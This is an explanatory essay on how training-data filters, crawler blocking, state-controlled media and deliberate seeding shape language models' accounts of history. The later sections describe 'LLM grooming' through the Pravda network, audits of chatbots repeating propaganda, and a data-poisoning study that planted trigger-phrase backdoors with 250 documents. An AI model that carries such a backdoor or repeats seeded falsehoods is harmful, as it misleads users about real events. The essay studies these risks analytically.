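Governments sometimes take down their own web pages. In early February 2025 the New York Times counted more than 8,000 pages that US agencies had removed from their websites within a few days, while carrying out President Trump's orders on diversity and gender. Volunteers and web archives had saved many of them. In March the Defense Department removed pages about the Navajo code talkers and about the baseball player Jackie Robinson's army service, then restored them after protests. An AI company's crawler that visited the site while those pages were down would have missed them, even though nobody at the company had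 chosen to exclude them.

Website owners can also ask crawlers to stay away, usually with a short file called robots.txt. In *Consent in Crisis* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues examined the sites behind C4, a 2019 web corpus that many developers have copied. They found that within a single year, restrictions came to cover more than 5% of all its text and more than 28% of the text from its most important and actively maintained sources. In July 2025 Cloudflare, which delivers a large share of the world's web pages, began blocking AI crawlers by default for new customers. A month later Reddit said it would block the Internet Archive from most of its pages because AI companies had been collecting Reddit posts from the archive's copies.

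Publishers have good reasons to block crawlers, since they want payment for their work or control over it. But blocking affects the record unevenly, because a newspaper with lawyers and a subscription business is more likely to do it than a site that wants its text copied as widely as possible.

The restrictions can also apply to text collected before they were introduced. The Swiss team that built *Apertus* (2025), a fully open model, applied current robots.txt files to older crawls. If a newspaper blocks AI crawlers today, its 2014 report on a massacre is removed from the corpus, even though the crawler was free to copy it at the time. This respects the owner's wishes, but it also means that the amount of usable text about a past event can shrink year by year.

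### Languages

English makes up a little over 40% of the pages in recent crawls by Common Crawl, the non-profit whose copies of the web are the basis of most open corpora. About 0.2% of the pages are in Hindi, which has several hundred million native speakers.

Many developers then narrow the selection further, for example by keeping only documents in English. *Data Darwinism Part I* (2026) describes a corpus of scientific books and papers restricted in this way. Levine and colleagues did the same for talkie, and explained that checking a corpus requires close familiarity with its documents and that they are native English speakers. The reason is sensible, but the restriction excludes witnesses who wrote in other languages unless someone translated their accounts. A model trained this way learns about a famine in Bengal mostly from people who wrote about it in English, including the officials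 who governed Bengal at the time.

### How the filters work

Developers use four main kinds of automatic filter, often one after another.

Blocklists are the crudest filters. The makers of C4 dropped every page containing any word from a public list of obscene terms, whatever the context. In *Toxicity of the Commons*, Arnett, Jones and colleagues (2024) found that one word from such lists appeared often in a set of historical newspapers, where it always referred to female dogs or other animals.

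A toxicity classifier is a small model trained on labelled examples to estimate how hateful, sexual or violent a text is. The developer sets a threshold and removes or flags any text that scores above it. Most of these classifiers were trained on modern web comments, which makes them less reliable on older text. Arnett and colleagues tested one on Common Corpus, a large collection of public-domain text, and it gave higher toxicity scores to passages with many capital letters, which are common in old newspapers. It also seemed to score passages too high when they contained words such as "fear" and "army".

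Quality classifiers score pages by how well written or useful they appear to be. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz, 2026) describes the usual method. A large language model rates a sample of pages for educational value, from 0 to 5. A much smaller model then learns to imitate those ratings, because running the large one on billions of pages would cost too much. The developer keeps only pages that score above a threshold, for example those that score at least 3. In the paper's sample of 100,000 pages, the average score was about 1.2.

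They asked another model to reword these pages in the style of Wikipedia without changing the information. Scores rose under all three classifiers they tested, and between 5% and 7% of the pages went from rejected to accepted. The scores therefore depend on style as well as content. A survivor's rambling account of a deportation might well score lower than an encyclopedia's summary of it, although the summary depends on such accounts.

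Deduplication removes copies and near-copies. The settings in *Data Darwinism Part I* show how it works. The software computes 112 numbers from the short word sequences in each document, arranges them in 14 groups of 8, and treats two documents as duplicates if any whole group matches. If J is the proportion of word sequences that two documents have in common, out of all those in either, the chance of a match is

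P = 1 − (1 − J<sup>8</sup>)<sup>14</sup>

The probability that deduplication treats two documents as duplicates is 5% when their similarity, J, is 0.5, and 92% when it is 0.8. This step removed 22% of the documents. Removing most duplicates does no harm to the historical record, and it stops a press release on 500 websites from counting 500 times. But deduplication can also remove distinct documents that share a form. If a court took hundreds of statements about a massacre on the same printed questionnaire, and only the short answers differed, deduplication might keep just a few of them. The same pipeline discarded files smaller than 8 kilobytes, roughly 1,300 words of English, as spam or fragments. This rule is reasonable for scientific books, but it would remove most letters.

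### What audits of the filters have found

The best-known audit is *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), in which Jesse Dodge and colleagues examined pages that the blocklist had removed from C4. Only about a third were in groups of mainly sexual text. The rest included medical, scientific, legal and political pages. They also estimated that the list removed 42% of the documents in African American English, compared with about 6% of those in white American English.

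A year later, Suchin Gururangan and colleagues published *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022). They rebuilt the quality filter that OpenAI had described for GPT-3 and ran it on articles from American high-school newspapers. The filter favoured papers from larger schools in wealthier, better-educated and more urban areas. More importantly for historical fidelity, it did little to separate factually reliable news from unreliable news. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) cites the work as evidence that quality filters systematically exclude some communities.

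In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) compared seven filters on samples of a 2024 web crawl. They counted how many mentions of named people each filter removed, separately for Western men, Western women, and men and women from formerly colonized countries or minorities. Each range below runs from the least affected group to the most affected.

| Filter | Mentions of named people removed |
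|---|---|
| Three toxicity classifiers | 0.1% to 0.9% |
| List of slurs | 0.4% to 0.9% |
| C4's list of obscene words | 1.6% to 4.2% |
| Resemblance to Wikipedia | 11.2% to 17.2% |
| Resemblance to pages that Reddit users linked to | 33.1% to 44.6% |

Here the quality filters removed far more text than the filters against hateful or obscene language, which get most of the public criticism. The word lists generally affected women more than men, while the quality filters affected men more. The word "slave" was among the most frequent matches for the list of slurs. The overall loss is small, under 1% of sentences, but it is presumably greater in texts about slavery.

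Stranisci and Hardmeier could count only people they could match to an entry in Wikidata, the database that accompanies Wikipedia, so their figures leave out the people who are easiest to lose from the record. For example, a villager named only in a single testimony would not be in their totals.

In a later audit, *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) compared filters' decisions with human judgments. They ran four filters on English web text and had two linguistics students read 500 sentences. The students would have kept 88.5% of the sentences that the filters had flagged. That figure can't be generalized to everything filters remove from the web, because the researchers deliberately chose many sentences on which the filters disagreed. The students also agreed with each other only moderately.

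The same audit examined sentences that at least one filter had flagged. Among these, C4's list flagged 61% of the sentences mentioning women and 47% of those mentioning men. The choice of filter therefore affects whose mentions are removed, though these rates don't measure how much text about women is removed overall.

Recent pipelines tend to combine several scores and reject a page that fails any of them. *CuraWeb* (2026) scores pages for writing, coherence, completeness and safety, and this step cut the corpus from 34.2 to 23.2 billion documents. *Edu-QuRating* (2026) started from 322 million rows that had already passed an educational filter, and kept the 16% that scored above the median for factual accuracy, lesson engagement and pedagogical structure. If the three scores were unrelated, 12.5% would have passed (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5). A fully accurate transcript of a truth commission hearing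 could be removed for scoring low on lesson engagement.

Outsiders can examine these pipelines because their developers described them. Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports and found that developers now tend to disclose neither the scripts nor the results of filtering. The reports on GPT-4, Claude, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-2 did not mention filtering training data for harmful content. Even open projects can lose the evidence of what they filtered out. The team behind Salamandra, a family of open models, published its filtering software but, according to the *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), did not keep the raw data.

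### Do filters remove testimony about atrocities?

The evidence is indirect, because nobody appears to have tested whether the filters used to select training data affect survivor testimony differently from encyclopedia and news pages about the same events. The test would be fairly easy. Researchers could run the published filters on a public collection of testimony and a matched set of those pages, then compare what is left.

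Some of the evidence suggests a real risk that filters will remove truthful accounts of violence and prejudice. Arnett and colleagues tested several language models as annotators of historical text, and all of them were more sensitive to violence than to any kind of prejudice. Their category of violence includes "overly graphic descriptions", which could cover an honest account of a massacre. *Pile of Law* (2022), which describes a corpus of legal documents, reports that much of the offensive language in court records is there because a judge is describing the facts of a case. The researchers left their corpus unfiltered, partly so that others could build filters that take context into account. In the 2026 audit, the students marked only 16 sentences as worth keeping because they were first-person testimony about hatred or discrimination. These sentences are the closest match to survivor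 testimony in any of these studies.

Other evidence suggests that toxicity filters remove little testimony. The toxicity classifiers that Stranisci and Hardmeier tested removed under 1% of mentions. Arnett and colleagues told annotators to give a score of 0 to text that mentions violence objectively, and at most 3% of texts in any of their datasets received the top score. If testimony does disappear on a large scale, quality filters seem a more likely cause than toxicity filters because they remove much more text.

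Arnett and colleagues also propose alternatives to deletion, such as keeping mildly toxic passages with a content warning and having a model rewrite the worst into a "detoxified" form. This might be a fair compromise for a racist editorial, but rewriting testimony would sanitize the training text itself. A later search of the corpus would find a document on the event and no sign that anyone had softened it.

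### What two filters do to a share

The following figures are illustrative, since no one has measured the real ones. Suppose survivor testimony makes up 10% of the documents about an event. A filter keeps 40% of the testimony and 80% of everything else. If s is the share of testimony before filtering, k<sub>1</sub> the fraction of testimony kept and k<sub>2</sub> the fraction of other documents kept, the new share is

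s′ = s·k<sub>1</sub> / (s·k<sub>1</sub> + (1 − s)·k<sub>2</sub>)

which gives 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.72), or 5.3%. Starting from 10,000 documents, with a second filter of the same kind, the numbers run as follows.

| | Testimony | Other documents | Share of testimony |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10% |
| After one filter | 400 | 7,200 | 5.3% |
| After two filters | 160 | 5,760 | 2.7% |

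Each filter multiplies the ratio of testimony to other documents by k<sub>1</sub>/k<sub>2</sub>, which is one half here, so two filters take it from 1:9 to 1:18 to 1:36. Testimony's share does not change if a filter keeps the same fraction of both kinds of document (k<sub>1</sub> = k<sub>2</sub>), even if it removes many of them. But a filter that removes few documents can change the share substantially over several rounds if it keeps a slightly larger fraction of one kind.

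The second row of losses assumes that the second filter flags documents independently of the first. If both flagged the same documents, the second filter would remove little more. Real filters overlap only partly. In Stranisci and Hardmeier's comparison, one toxicity classifier flagged 36% of the sentences that another had flagged.

### How a changed filter could cause drift

Suppose one version of a model used the first filter and the next version used both. Testimony about the event would fall from 5.3% to 2.7% of the relevant documents. If the model's account of the event then changes, that is historical drift, even if the engineers only wanted better test scores. Loosening a filter could cause drift in the other direction and bring survivors' testimony back into the model's answers.

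A filter's decisions can change even when nobody edits its rule. *Edu-QuRating* keeps pages that score above the median of the whole dataset. If the next crawl contains many more polished lesson pages, perhaps written by AI, the median rises, and an unchanged page of testimony that used to pass will fail.

No published study seems to have traced a change in a model's account of an event to a changed filter. Doing so would require two versions of a model, the training data for each, and a way to rule out later causes such as fine-tuning. Few people outside the companies that build the models have all of these.

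Answers also do not necessarily change in proportion to the number of documents removed. If 2,000 documents give the death toll of a famine and a filter removes half, the remaining thousand are probably enough for a model to learn the figure. But if only three documents name a particular village and the filter removes two, the model may no longer mention the village. A survivor's words can remain in the training data after a filter removes her own account, for example in a newspaper article that quotes her. Answers also depend on the question, since "What did survivors say?" makes words from testimony more probable than "What happened?" does, whatever share of the corpus testimony makes up.

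Nikhil Kandpal and colleagues measured part of this in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2023). They counted the training documents relevant to each of a large set of factual questions. One large model's accuracy rose from about 25% on questions with ten relevant documents to over 55% on those with ten thousand. That is roughly ten percentage points for every tenfold increase, so halving the number of documents would lower accuracy by about three points on average. Today's models are much better, and the slope may differ for them. But if the relationship has a similar shape, moderate filtering would do little harm to well-documented facts, and losses would add up mainly for facts that had few documents to begin with.

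The overall balance of views in a training corpus seems to carry over into the model. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) compared the political stances in the training data of three open model families with the stances of the models, and found a correlation of 0.88 across eight policy issues. It also found that differently curated pretraining corpora contained very similar stances, which suggests that changes in filtering may not alter the overall balance much. Both results are about political opinions, such as support for welfare spending, and may not hold for the details of an event, which can depend on a handful of documents.

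### Models trained only on old text

Models such as talkie offer a cleaner view of how much the corpus matters, because their builders can hold other things constant. Levine and colleagues trained a "modern twin" with the same design as talkie on recent web text. Underwood and colleagues later tested both on questions whose answers come from English-language texts of 1831 to 1930. When they had to recognize the missing words in a period passage, talkie gave the highest probability to the authentic answer 39.5% of the time and its twin 18.2%. On factual knowledge and inference the scores were 44.0% and 34.1%. (Commercial models still did better than talkie when they had to write answers of their own.)

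The historian Benjamin Breen tested the chatbot talkie before its release, and in *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?* he shows why it doesn't report what people thought in 1930. Breen asked 100 copies what year it was, and the median answer was around 1860. One reply gave James Buchanan as president and Lincoln as his expected successor. When Breen asked 70 copies about themselves, the replies overwhelmingly described men, surprisingly often living in London, with professions that included physician, journalist and gentleman.

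Those are roughly the people who published books in English in the nineteenth century, not a cross-section of any population. But part of the result may come from fine-tuning. The talkie team used etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides and similar books, one of them from 1859, to teach the model to converse, and Breen thinks this biased the chatbot towards polite Victorian society.

*A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) lists the sources for TypewriterLM, a model trained on English text from 1700 to 1913. Digitized books from Harvard Library make up 97.7% of the training text. Proceedings of the Old Bailey, the London criminal court where servants and labourers gave evidence in their own words, make up 0.07%. Luo and colleagues included the court records to widen the range of voices, but such a small share can do little to offset the books from a university library.

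*What Do Historical Language Models Model?* concludes that these models represent the structure of surviving archives and do not simulate past minds or populations. Claims about what a body of text contains are therefore better supported than claims about what people believed. Polay and colleagues worry about users who don't make this distinction. They write that when talkie answers that women are intellectually inferior to men, a casual user has no reason to see this as the view of a mostly white elite rather than something everyone accepted. They also object that the talkie team has not released its training data. The team warns that the model reflects the culture and values of its texts, but this is a weaker warning than saying whose texts they were.

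Modern chatbots are trained on far broader corpora, and fine-tuning makes them sound more careful, but the same limit applies to them on any subject where one group did most of the writing.

### The case for filtering, and for rebalancing

Unfiltered text would not be a better record. Much of the raw web is spam, advertising and machine-generated filler, and a model that learned from all of it would be worse at history and everything else. Cleaning can also rescue old documents, as the OCR experiments showed. Filters that catch hateful text will presumably remove some Holocaust denial, which should make a model's answers more faithful to the record. Arnett and colleagues add that developers of open models have a special reason to filter, because they can no longer put a safety check between the model and the user once people can download it.

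The better question is which filters to use and what to do about their side effects. Stranisci and colleagues want developers to publish how often a filter flags text about different groups, and to consult those groups. Polay and colleagues want archivists and historians to help design corpora from the start. Both proposals would make the losses visible, much as an archivist's list of destroyed files does.

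Developers could also rebalance a corpus on purpose. Underwood and colleagues did this on a small scale when they chose texts for their test. They began with a random selection of library books, looked for perspectives that were underrepresented in it, and added works by women, the life story of a formerly enslaved man, and English-language books printed in Ireland, India, China and Japan. They acknowledge that their 187 texts are therefore no longer a representative sample of what people published.

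Rebalancing needs a target, but no correct share of testimony exists. In the worked example, even the original 10% depended on who could write and which archive had money for a scanner. Someone has to decide which voices deserve more weight, and a government could use the same technique to promote its own version of events. But leaving the proportions alone is also a decision, and it favours whoever published most.

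Weighting also can't restore accounts that are missing from the training data. In the example, a developer could bring testimony back from 2.7% to 10% by showing the model each of the 160 surviving accounts four times. But the 840 accounts that the filters removed would still be missing, along with everything in them that the other 160 witnesses didn't see. Weighting can't help with a document like Setsuko's diary until someone puts it online, and not every owner will want to. Sand was somewhat relieved to find that the chatbots didn't have the translation.

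## How state-controlled media enters training data and changes answers

Governments with large state media add text to training corpora. Articles from state outlets are easy to collect because these outlets publish a lot, often without a paywall, and seem to block crawlers less often than independent ones.

*State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, Nature, May 2026) provides the most thorough evidence that this text affects models. It reports five studies about China and one across 37 countries. The studies examine state-coordinated media, meaning news text that a government has scripted or curated, whoever publishes it. This includes a script from the Chinese Communist Party's Publicity Department printed in a commercial newspaper, even if the newspaper doesn't identify the author.

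### Scripted text in an open corpus

The team searched for traces of two collections of articles in CulturaX, an open training corpus made from web crawls that has about 189 million Chinese documents. The first collection contained 530,694 newspaper articles from 2012 to 2022 that earlier research had traced to government scripts. The second contained 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches users "Xi Jinping Thought" with material from official sources.

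Their software counted every five-word sequence in a pair of documents and computed the cosine similarity, which runs from 0 for no shared sequences to 1 for the same sequences in the same proportions. Two documents that each have 400 sequences, with no repeats, and share 80 of them score 0.2, which the team used as the threshold for a match. Two research assistants read pairs that scored between 0.2 and 0.3. One judged that 86% of them involved copying, either from each other or from a common source, and the other judged that 95% did.

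About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese part of the corpus. The rate was higher in documents that named political leaders or institutions, from 3.28% to 23.98% depending on the name. The names included Mao Zedong and Deng Xiaoping, so some of this text is about the past. Documents about football and the weather matched at roughly the overall rate.

Princeton SPIA (2026), the public affairs school at one of the authors' universities, announced that state-scripted news was 41 times as common as Chinese Wikipedia entries. That figure overstates the difference because it compares copied text with a count of web addresses, which misses copies of Wikipedia on other sites. When the team searched for Wikipedia's text the same way it had searched for the scripts, the ratio was about 12 to 1.

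Only about 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site. The ten sites with the most matches included a biotech company's, a machine manufacturer's, and one for reading novels. Most of the documents shared passages with a state-coordinated article but did not reprint it in full. The team thinks official wording mostly diffuses across the Chinese internet, and less often appears because a site had to carry a script. A developer who excluded every official website would therefore still leave most of the matching documents in the training data.

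### Memorized phrases as evidence

OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their training data, so the team looked for traces of it in the models' output. Language models can reproduce a small part of their training text almost word for word. If a model correctly completes a long, unusual phrase, that phrase was probably in its training data.

Waight and colleagues picked the 1,000 twenty-word phrases most distinctive of state-coordinated media, and 1,000 distinctive of other Chinese web text. They gave each model the first ten words of a phrase and had it produce the most probable continuation. They then calculated the edit distance, which is the number of characters that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn the model's ending into the real one, and divided it by the length of the longer ending. They counted a phrase as memorized if the result was below 0.4.

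Five commercial models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the state phrases, and they completed phrases from other web text at the same or a lower rate. One state phrase urges readers to follow Xi Jinping Thought and strengthen the "Four Consciousnesses". The memorized phrases from other web text included disclaimers that a site doesn't necessarily endorse an article it has reprinted.

Guessing is an unlikely explanation, even if slogans are often easy to guess. The team estimated how predictable the phrases were and found the state phrases less predictable than the others. They got similar results with thirty-word phrases, and also found some memorization with randomly chosen passages of three sentences.

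If a model has memorized a text, that text was probably in the training corpus, but memorization doesn't measure how much of the corpus it made up. The team chose phrases because models were likely to have memorized them, so a rate of 10% doesn't mean that a tenth of the Chinese training text came from the state. A low rate wouldn't prove that the text was absent either, since models memorize little of what they are trained on.

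### Separating the script from the news

A corpus can contain state-coordinated text without it affecting any answers. To test for an effect, the team continued pretraining Llama 2 13B, an open Meta model that had seen very little Chinese, on up to 64,000 Chinese documents. They did this separately with three kinds of text, then gave every version the same fine-tuning in English.

Adding only scripted articles would have left the cause unclear. The answers might have become more favourable to China's government because of the scripts, because of the events that Chinese newspapers cover, or because people writing in Chinese tend to be kinder to China. The other two kinds of text help separate these explanations. One was unscripted news from the same state-controlled press, similar to the scripted articles in topic, date and length. The other was a random sample of Chinese web text of similar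 length, excluding documents that matched the state collections.

| Text added in pretraining | What it controls for | Answer to "Is China an autocracy?" |
|---|---|---|
| None | Starting point | Yes, with power concentrated in the central government |
| General Chinese web text | Reading more Chinese | Yes, led by the Communist Party |
| Unscripted state-controlled news | Topic, date and length | No, the political system is a "hybrid" |
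| Scripted news | | No, China is a democratic country |

GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, compared the new versions' answers with the original's on 144 questions about China. After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the new version gave the more favourable answer almost 80% of the time when asked in Chinese. All three kinds of text had some effect, so part of the shift comes from training on any Chinese text. The scripted news had the largest effect. The events alone can't explain the difference, because the unscripted news covered similar ones.

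The 80% figure measures how often one answer was more favourable than another, not how much more favourable it was. The comparison with unscripted news understates the state's total influence, because the government controlled those newspapers too. The experiment probably exaggerates the effect in one respect, as the team acknowledges, because the model was trained on the state's articles last, and later training text tends to influence a model more. In a commercial model, the same articles would be mixed with trillions of other words. The team repeated the experiment with a newer model, Llama 3.1, but could not reproduce a commercial company's training, whose details are secret.

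The effect spread to other languages, including English. It was strongest in traditional Chinese and then Japanese, which both share many characters with the simplified Chinese of the training articles, and weaker in Korean.

### The same question in Chinese and English

If commercial models had learned from similar text, their answers about China should be more favourable in Chinese than in English. The team asked GPT-3.5 the same questions in both languages and translated the answers so that nine research assistants could compare each pair without knowing which answer was originally in Chinese. For questions about China, they chose the answer to the Chinese-language version as more favourable 75.3% of the time. For other questions the figure was 52.8%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

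With a language model as the judge, the share was 72.6% for GPT-3.5 and 84.0% for GPT-4o, and 68.8% for Claude Sonnet and 88.2% for Claude Opus, so each company's larger model had the higher share. Some of the models also described Russia and North Korea more favorably in Chinese, but not Britain or the United States.

Because researchers' questions may not resemble what people actually ask, the team repeated the comparison with 822 questions about Xi Jinping or the Communist Party from a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, and 130 from Chinese question-and-answer sites. They found the same pattern. In a sample of political conversations in Chinese, half the users wanted ChatGPT to write something for them, such as a school essay, and 30% were looking for information or opinions. Slanted answers could therefore influence what users believe and also end up in new documents.

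### The audit of 37 countries

For the final study, the team chose countries that are home to at least 70% of the speakers of their national language, such as Turkmenistan, Hungary and Norway. A language spoken in many countries, like Spanish, would have mixed the influence of many governments. The team asked four models a total of 4,941 questions about these countries' leaders and institutions, each in English and in the national language, and compared the results with Reporters Without Borders' index of press freedom.

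For countries with less press freedom, models tended to be more favourable to the government when asked in the national language. For the freest countries, the language made little difference, or answers in the national language were slightly more critical. The models did not show this pattern for questions about the United States or China, so a generally positive tone in certain languages doesn't explain it.

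This result is still a correlation. Countries with little press freedom also differ from others in wealth and in how much independent text their citizens put online, and developers may put less effort into fine-tuning for some of their languages. The team accepts that each of its studies has other possible explanations, but argues that state control of the media best fits all six. That seems right for China, where the training experiment provides a mechanism. It is plausible for the other countries, but nobody has traced scripts from Turkmenistan, for example, into a training corpus and then into a model's answers.

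Institutional text other than state propaganda might also have this effect. In a smaller study of vaccination schedules, the team found signs that public health agencies influence models in much the same way. The team expects the influence to be strongest when an institution publishes a lot on a subject, repeats the same wording, and uses a language that is rare in the training data and spoken mainly in one country.

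### Favourable tone and historical accuracy

None of the six studies measured whether models were right about past events. The judges chose which of two answers reflected better on a country or its leaders. An answer that credited a government with a real fall in infant mortality would win that comparison and might be entirely accurate, but an answer that left out a famine would also win.

Tone still matters in accounts of history, because a flattering account can make an event seem ordinary without containing a false sentence. But these studies didn't check the models' answers against a documented account of each event, which would be necessary to conclude that state-coordinated media makes models' accounts of history worse.

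The results are also evidence of slant and not of drift, because the team compared languages and not dates.

### The repeat on newer models

The original tests used models from 2023 and 2024. After Nature accepted the paper in April 2026, the team repeated the main tests on newer models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Every newer model was still more favourable to Chinese leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, was strongly favourable in both languages and used official phrases such as "whole-process people's democracy" even in English. Messing, a co-author, reports a strong negative correlation (−0.89) between press freedom and favourable answers in the national language, so answers tended to be more favourable where the press was less free.

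Messing also found much higher rates of memorization in newer models. Larger models memorize more, so an increase is likely, but changes in the test may account for some of it. According to *Memorization Evidence*, the page that documents this part, the newer models were instructed to continue the text without comment and could write up to 256 tokens, compared with 64 for the older ones. The scoring software then looked for the best match anywhere in the completion. The team also applied the new scoring to the older models, but their shorter answers gave it fewer places to find a match.

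Newer models also tended to show a larger gap between their Chinese and English answers, with the Chinese answers more positive about China. This comparison over time is the closest this research comes to evidence of drift. But the gap would also grow if only the English answers became more critical, and it doesn't show which facts about the past appeared or disappeared.

### State media from 136 countries

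Scripts are hard to trace outside China, but anyone can look up which websites belong to state outlets. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (October 2026), Li, Haider and colleagues published a dataset of 118 million articles from these sites, in 114 languages. They extracted the articles from FineWeb, a family of open training corpora, and used State Media Monitor, a database of state and public media, to help label each outlet as controlled or independent. They class the BBC as independent state media and the Russian broadcaster RT as controlled.

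In English web crawls, controlled outlets accounted for 39% of state media pages in 2013 and 93% in 2025. Over the same period, state media as a whole fell from 0.36% to 0.19% of all English pages, so controlled outlets' share of all English pages rose from roughly 0.14% to 0.18%.

| Share of all English pages | 2013 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled state media | 0.14% | 0.18% |
| Independent state media | 0.22% | 0.01% |

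Controlled outlets' share of the crawl rose only a little, while independent public broadcasters almost vanished from it. Li and colleagues attribute the sharp drop in 2024 to publishers blocking crawlers. They applied the database's 2025 labels to every year, although the status of some outlets has changed. For example, the US agency that runs Voice of America moved from independent to controlled in 2025. With the 2022 labels, the controlled share of state media pages still rises from 33% to 82%.

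State outlets supplied a far larger share of pages in languages with little text online: 17.8% in Uyghur, 8.3% in Turkmen and 7.8% in Belarusian. A high share isn't necessarily a sign of propaganda, since state media also supplied 7.7% of pages in Norwegian Nynorsk, all from independent outlets. The share for Chinese was only 0.2%, compared with the 1.64% that Waight and colleagues found. Li and colleagues counted pages on the outlets' own websites, while Waight and colleagues looked for official wording anywhere, so the two figures don't conflict.

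The dataset also shows how state outlets retell recent history. In English, the Russian outlets published about fifty times as many articles as the Ukrainian ones and supplied at least 95% of the extracted statements on most topics related to Crimea. One Russian article says the peninsula "rejoined Russia", while a Ukrainian one says Russia annexed it.

### When a chatbot retrieves state media

Articles that were never in a model's training data can also influence its answers if the chatbot's software finds them during a search. Li and colleagues tested this with 720 questions about 251 disputed territories. They asked four models, in the languages of the countries that claim each territory, which country it belongs to, and put state media articles in the models' input.

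The articles made the models' English answers agree less with Wikipedia in half of the 16 combinations of model, article language and retrieval method. They made little difference in six and increased agreement in two. Articles retrieved from Wikipedia itself increased agreement in seven of eight combinations, which is unsurprising because the answers were compared with Wikipedia.

The models' answers depended heavily on which articles they received. When questions in Russian brought up only Russian outlets and questions in Ukrainian only Ukrainian ones, the answers differed most between languages, especially if the articles were in English and so probably meant for foreigners. When the models received articles from all the claimants together, their answers were more consistent across languages but agreed least with Wikipedia, the measure of accuracy used here.

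The models were old by October 2026 (the best was GPT-4o), and real chatbots don't search only state media. Still, the experiment shows how a chatbot's account of the past could change overnight, since a search can bring up an article that a ministry published the same day.

### Deliberate seeding and the Pravda network

Waight and colleagues believe the influence they measured has so far been unintentional, since governments scripted those articles for human readers. But some people want to influence models on purpose. John Mark Dougan, a former Florida deputy sheriff who fled to Moscow, told a round table there in January 2025 that by spreading Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI" (quoted in The Daily Declaration, 2025).

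Dougan already ran a network of 167 websites that posed as local American newspapers. In June 2024 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten leading chatbots on false stories from this network. The chatbots repeated the stories in about a third of their answers.

The Pravda network, a larger operation, consists of some 150 websites in dozens of languages, which mostly republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin accounts. The American Sunlight Project, a research group in Washington, estimated that the network published at least 3.6 million articles a year, although few people visit the sites. The group suggested that the articles might be intended for web crawlers, and called the practice "LLM grooming". In March 2025 NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread, and again found that they repeated the claims about a third of the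 time.

These audits show that chatbots repeated false claims, but not that the Pravda network caused them to. The same claims also circulated on social media and in Russian state media. A chatbot might have found them through a search, without any Pravda article in its training data. Auditors who pick claims they know to be circulating will also find more failures than an ordinary user would.

Maxim Alyukov, Mykola Makhortykh and colleagues tested the explanation more directly in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025). They asked four chatbots about claims associated with the network. Only 5% of the answers repeated disinformation, and 8% referred to Pravda websites, mostly with a warning that the source was unverified or disputed. These references tended to appear when reliable outlets had hardly covered the subject. Alyukov and colleagues concluded that the problem came more from a shortage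 of good sources on narrow subjects than from successful manipulation.

A newer test also suggests that the effects are limited. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard wrote a neutral and a leading question about each of 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025. In July, they put all 30 questions to six popular chatbots. All six rejected the premise of a leading question about why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery, which Russia had in fact shelled.

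On average, the chatbots debunked the false stories about three-quarters of the time. NPR counted an answer as a debunking only if it was right at the beginning and the end and assessed the evidence correctly in between. The chatbots left a story unchallenged less often than traditional search engines did, even though a search engine counted as failing only if every relevant link on the first page repeated the falsehood. The AI summaries above search results did worse than both, and Microsoft Bing's summaries failed to debunk the stories most of the time. Google objected that people rarely ask such questions in normal use, and that many of the "failed" answers contained useful context.

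Some failures were subtle. When asked about a fake report that thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally, Meta AI attributed the report to the magazine Le Point, which had never published it. Meta AI did not caution that official confirmation was missing until the sixth paragraph of its answer.

The test was in English. Its stories were only a few months old and all the chatbots could search the web, so it mostly measured how well chatbots judge what they retrieve. It can't rule out that older propaganda has affected what models learned in training, particularly in other languages.

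Results also depend on the model. The Decoder's *How easily can Russian propaganda fool AI models?* describes an Estonian benchmark that tested sixty models on Russian narratives in three languages. Anthropic's Claude models scored highest, and models from the French company Mistral ranked in the bottom third. A Claude model graded the answers, which may have raised the Claude models' scores, although disinformation experts had checked its grading.

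### What poisoning experiments show

Data poisoning means putting text into a training corpus to change how a model behaves. The best-known result is from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), by Alexandra Souly, Javier Rando and colleagues at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and other institutions. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on corpora that contained a few poisoned documents. Each began like a normal page, then continued with an unusual trigger phrase and random tokens.

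With 250 such documents in the training data, models of every size produced gibberish whenever a prompt contained the trigger. This included the largest model, which was trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. People sometimes infer from this that 250 web pages could change what a model says about a war.

A simplified calculation shows why that doesn't follow. Suppose a model's probability of repeating a false claim is just the claim's share of the documents on the subject, with f false documents and t truthful ones:

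P = f / (f + t)

A made-up trigger phrase appears nowhere else, so t is 0 and P is 1, however large the corpus is. For a well-known massacre with 10,000 truthful documents, 250 false ones give P = 250/10,250, or 2.4%. For a village event with only 20 truthful documents, the same 250 give 93%. Real models don't simply count documents, and developers' filters and deduplication might remove many of the false ones. But the calculation suggests obscure events are much more exposed than famous ones, which fits the finding that chatbots cited Pravda sites mainly where other coverage was thin.

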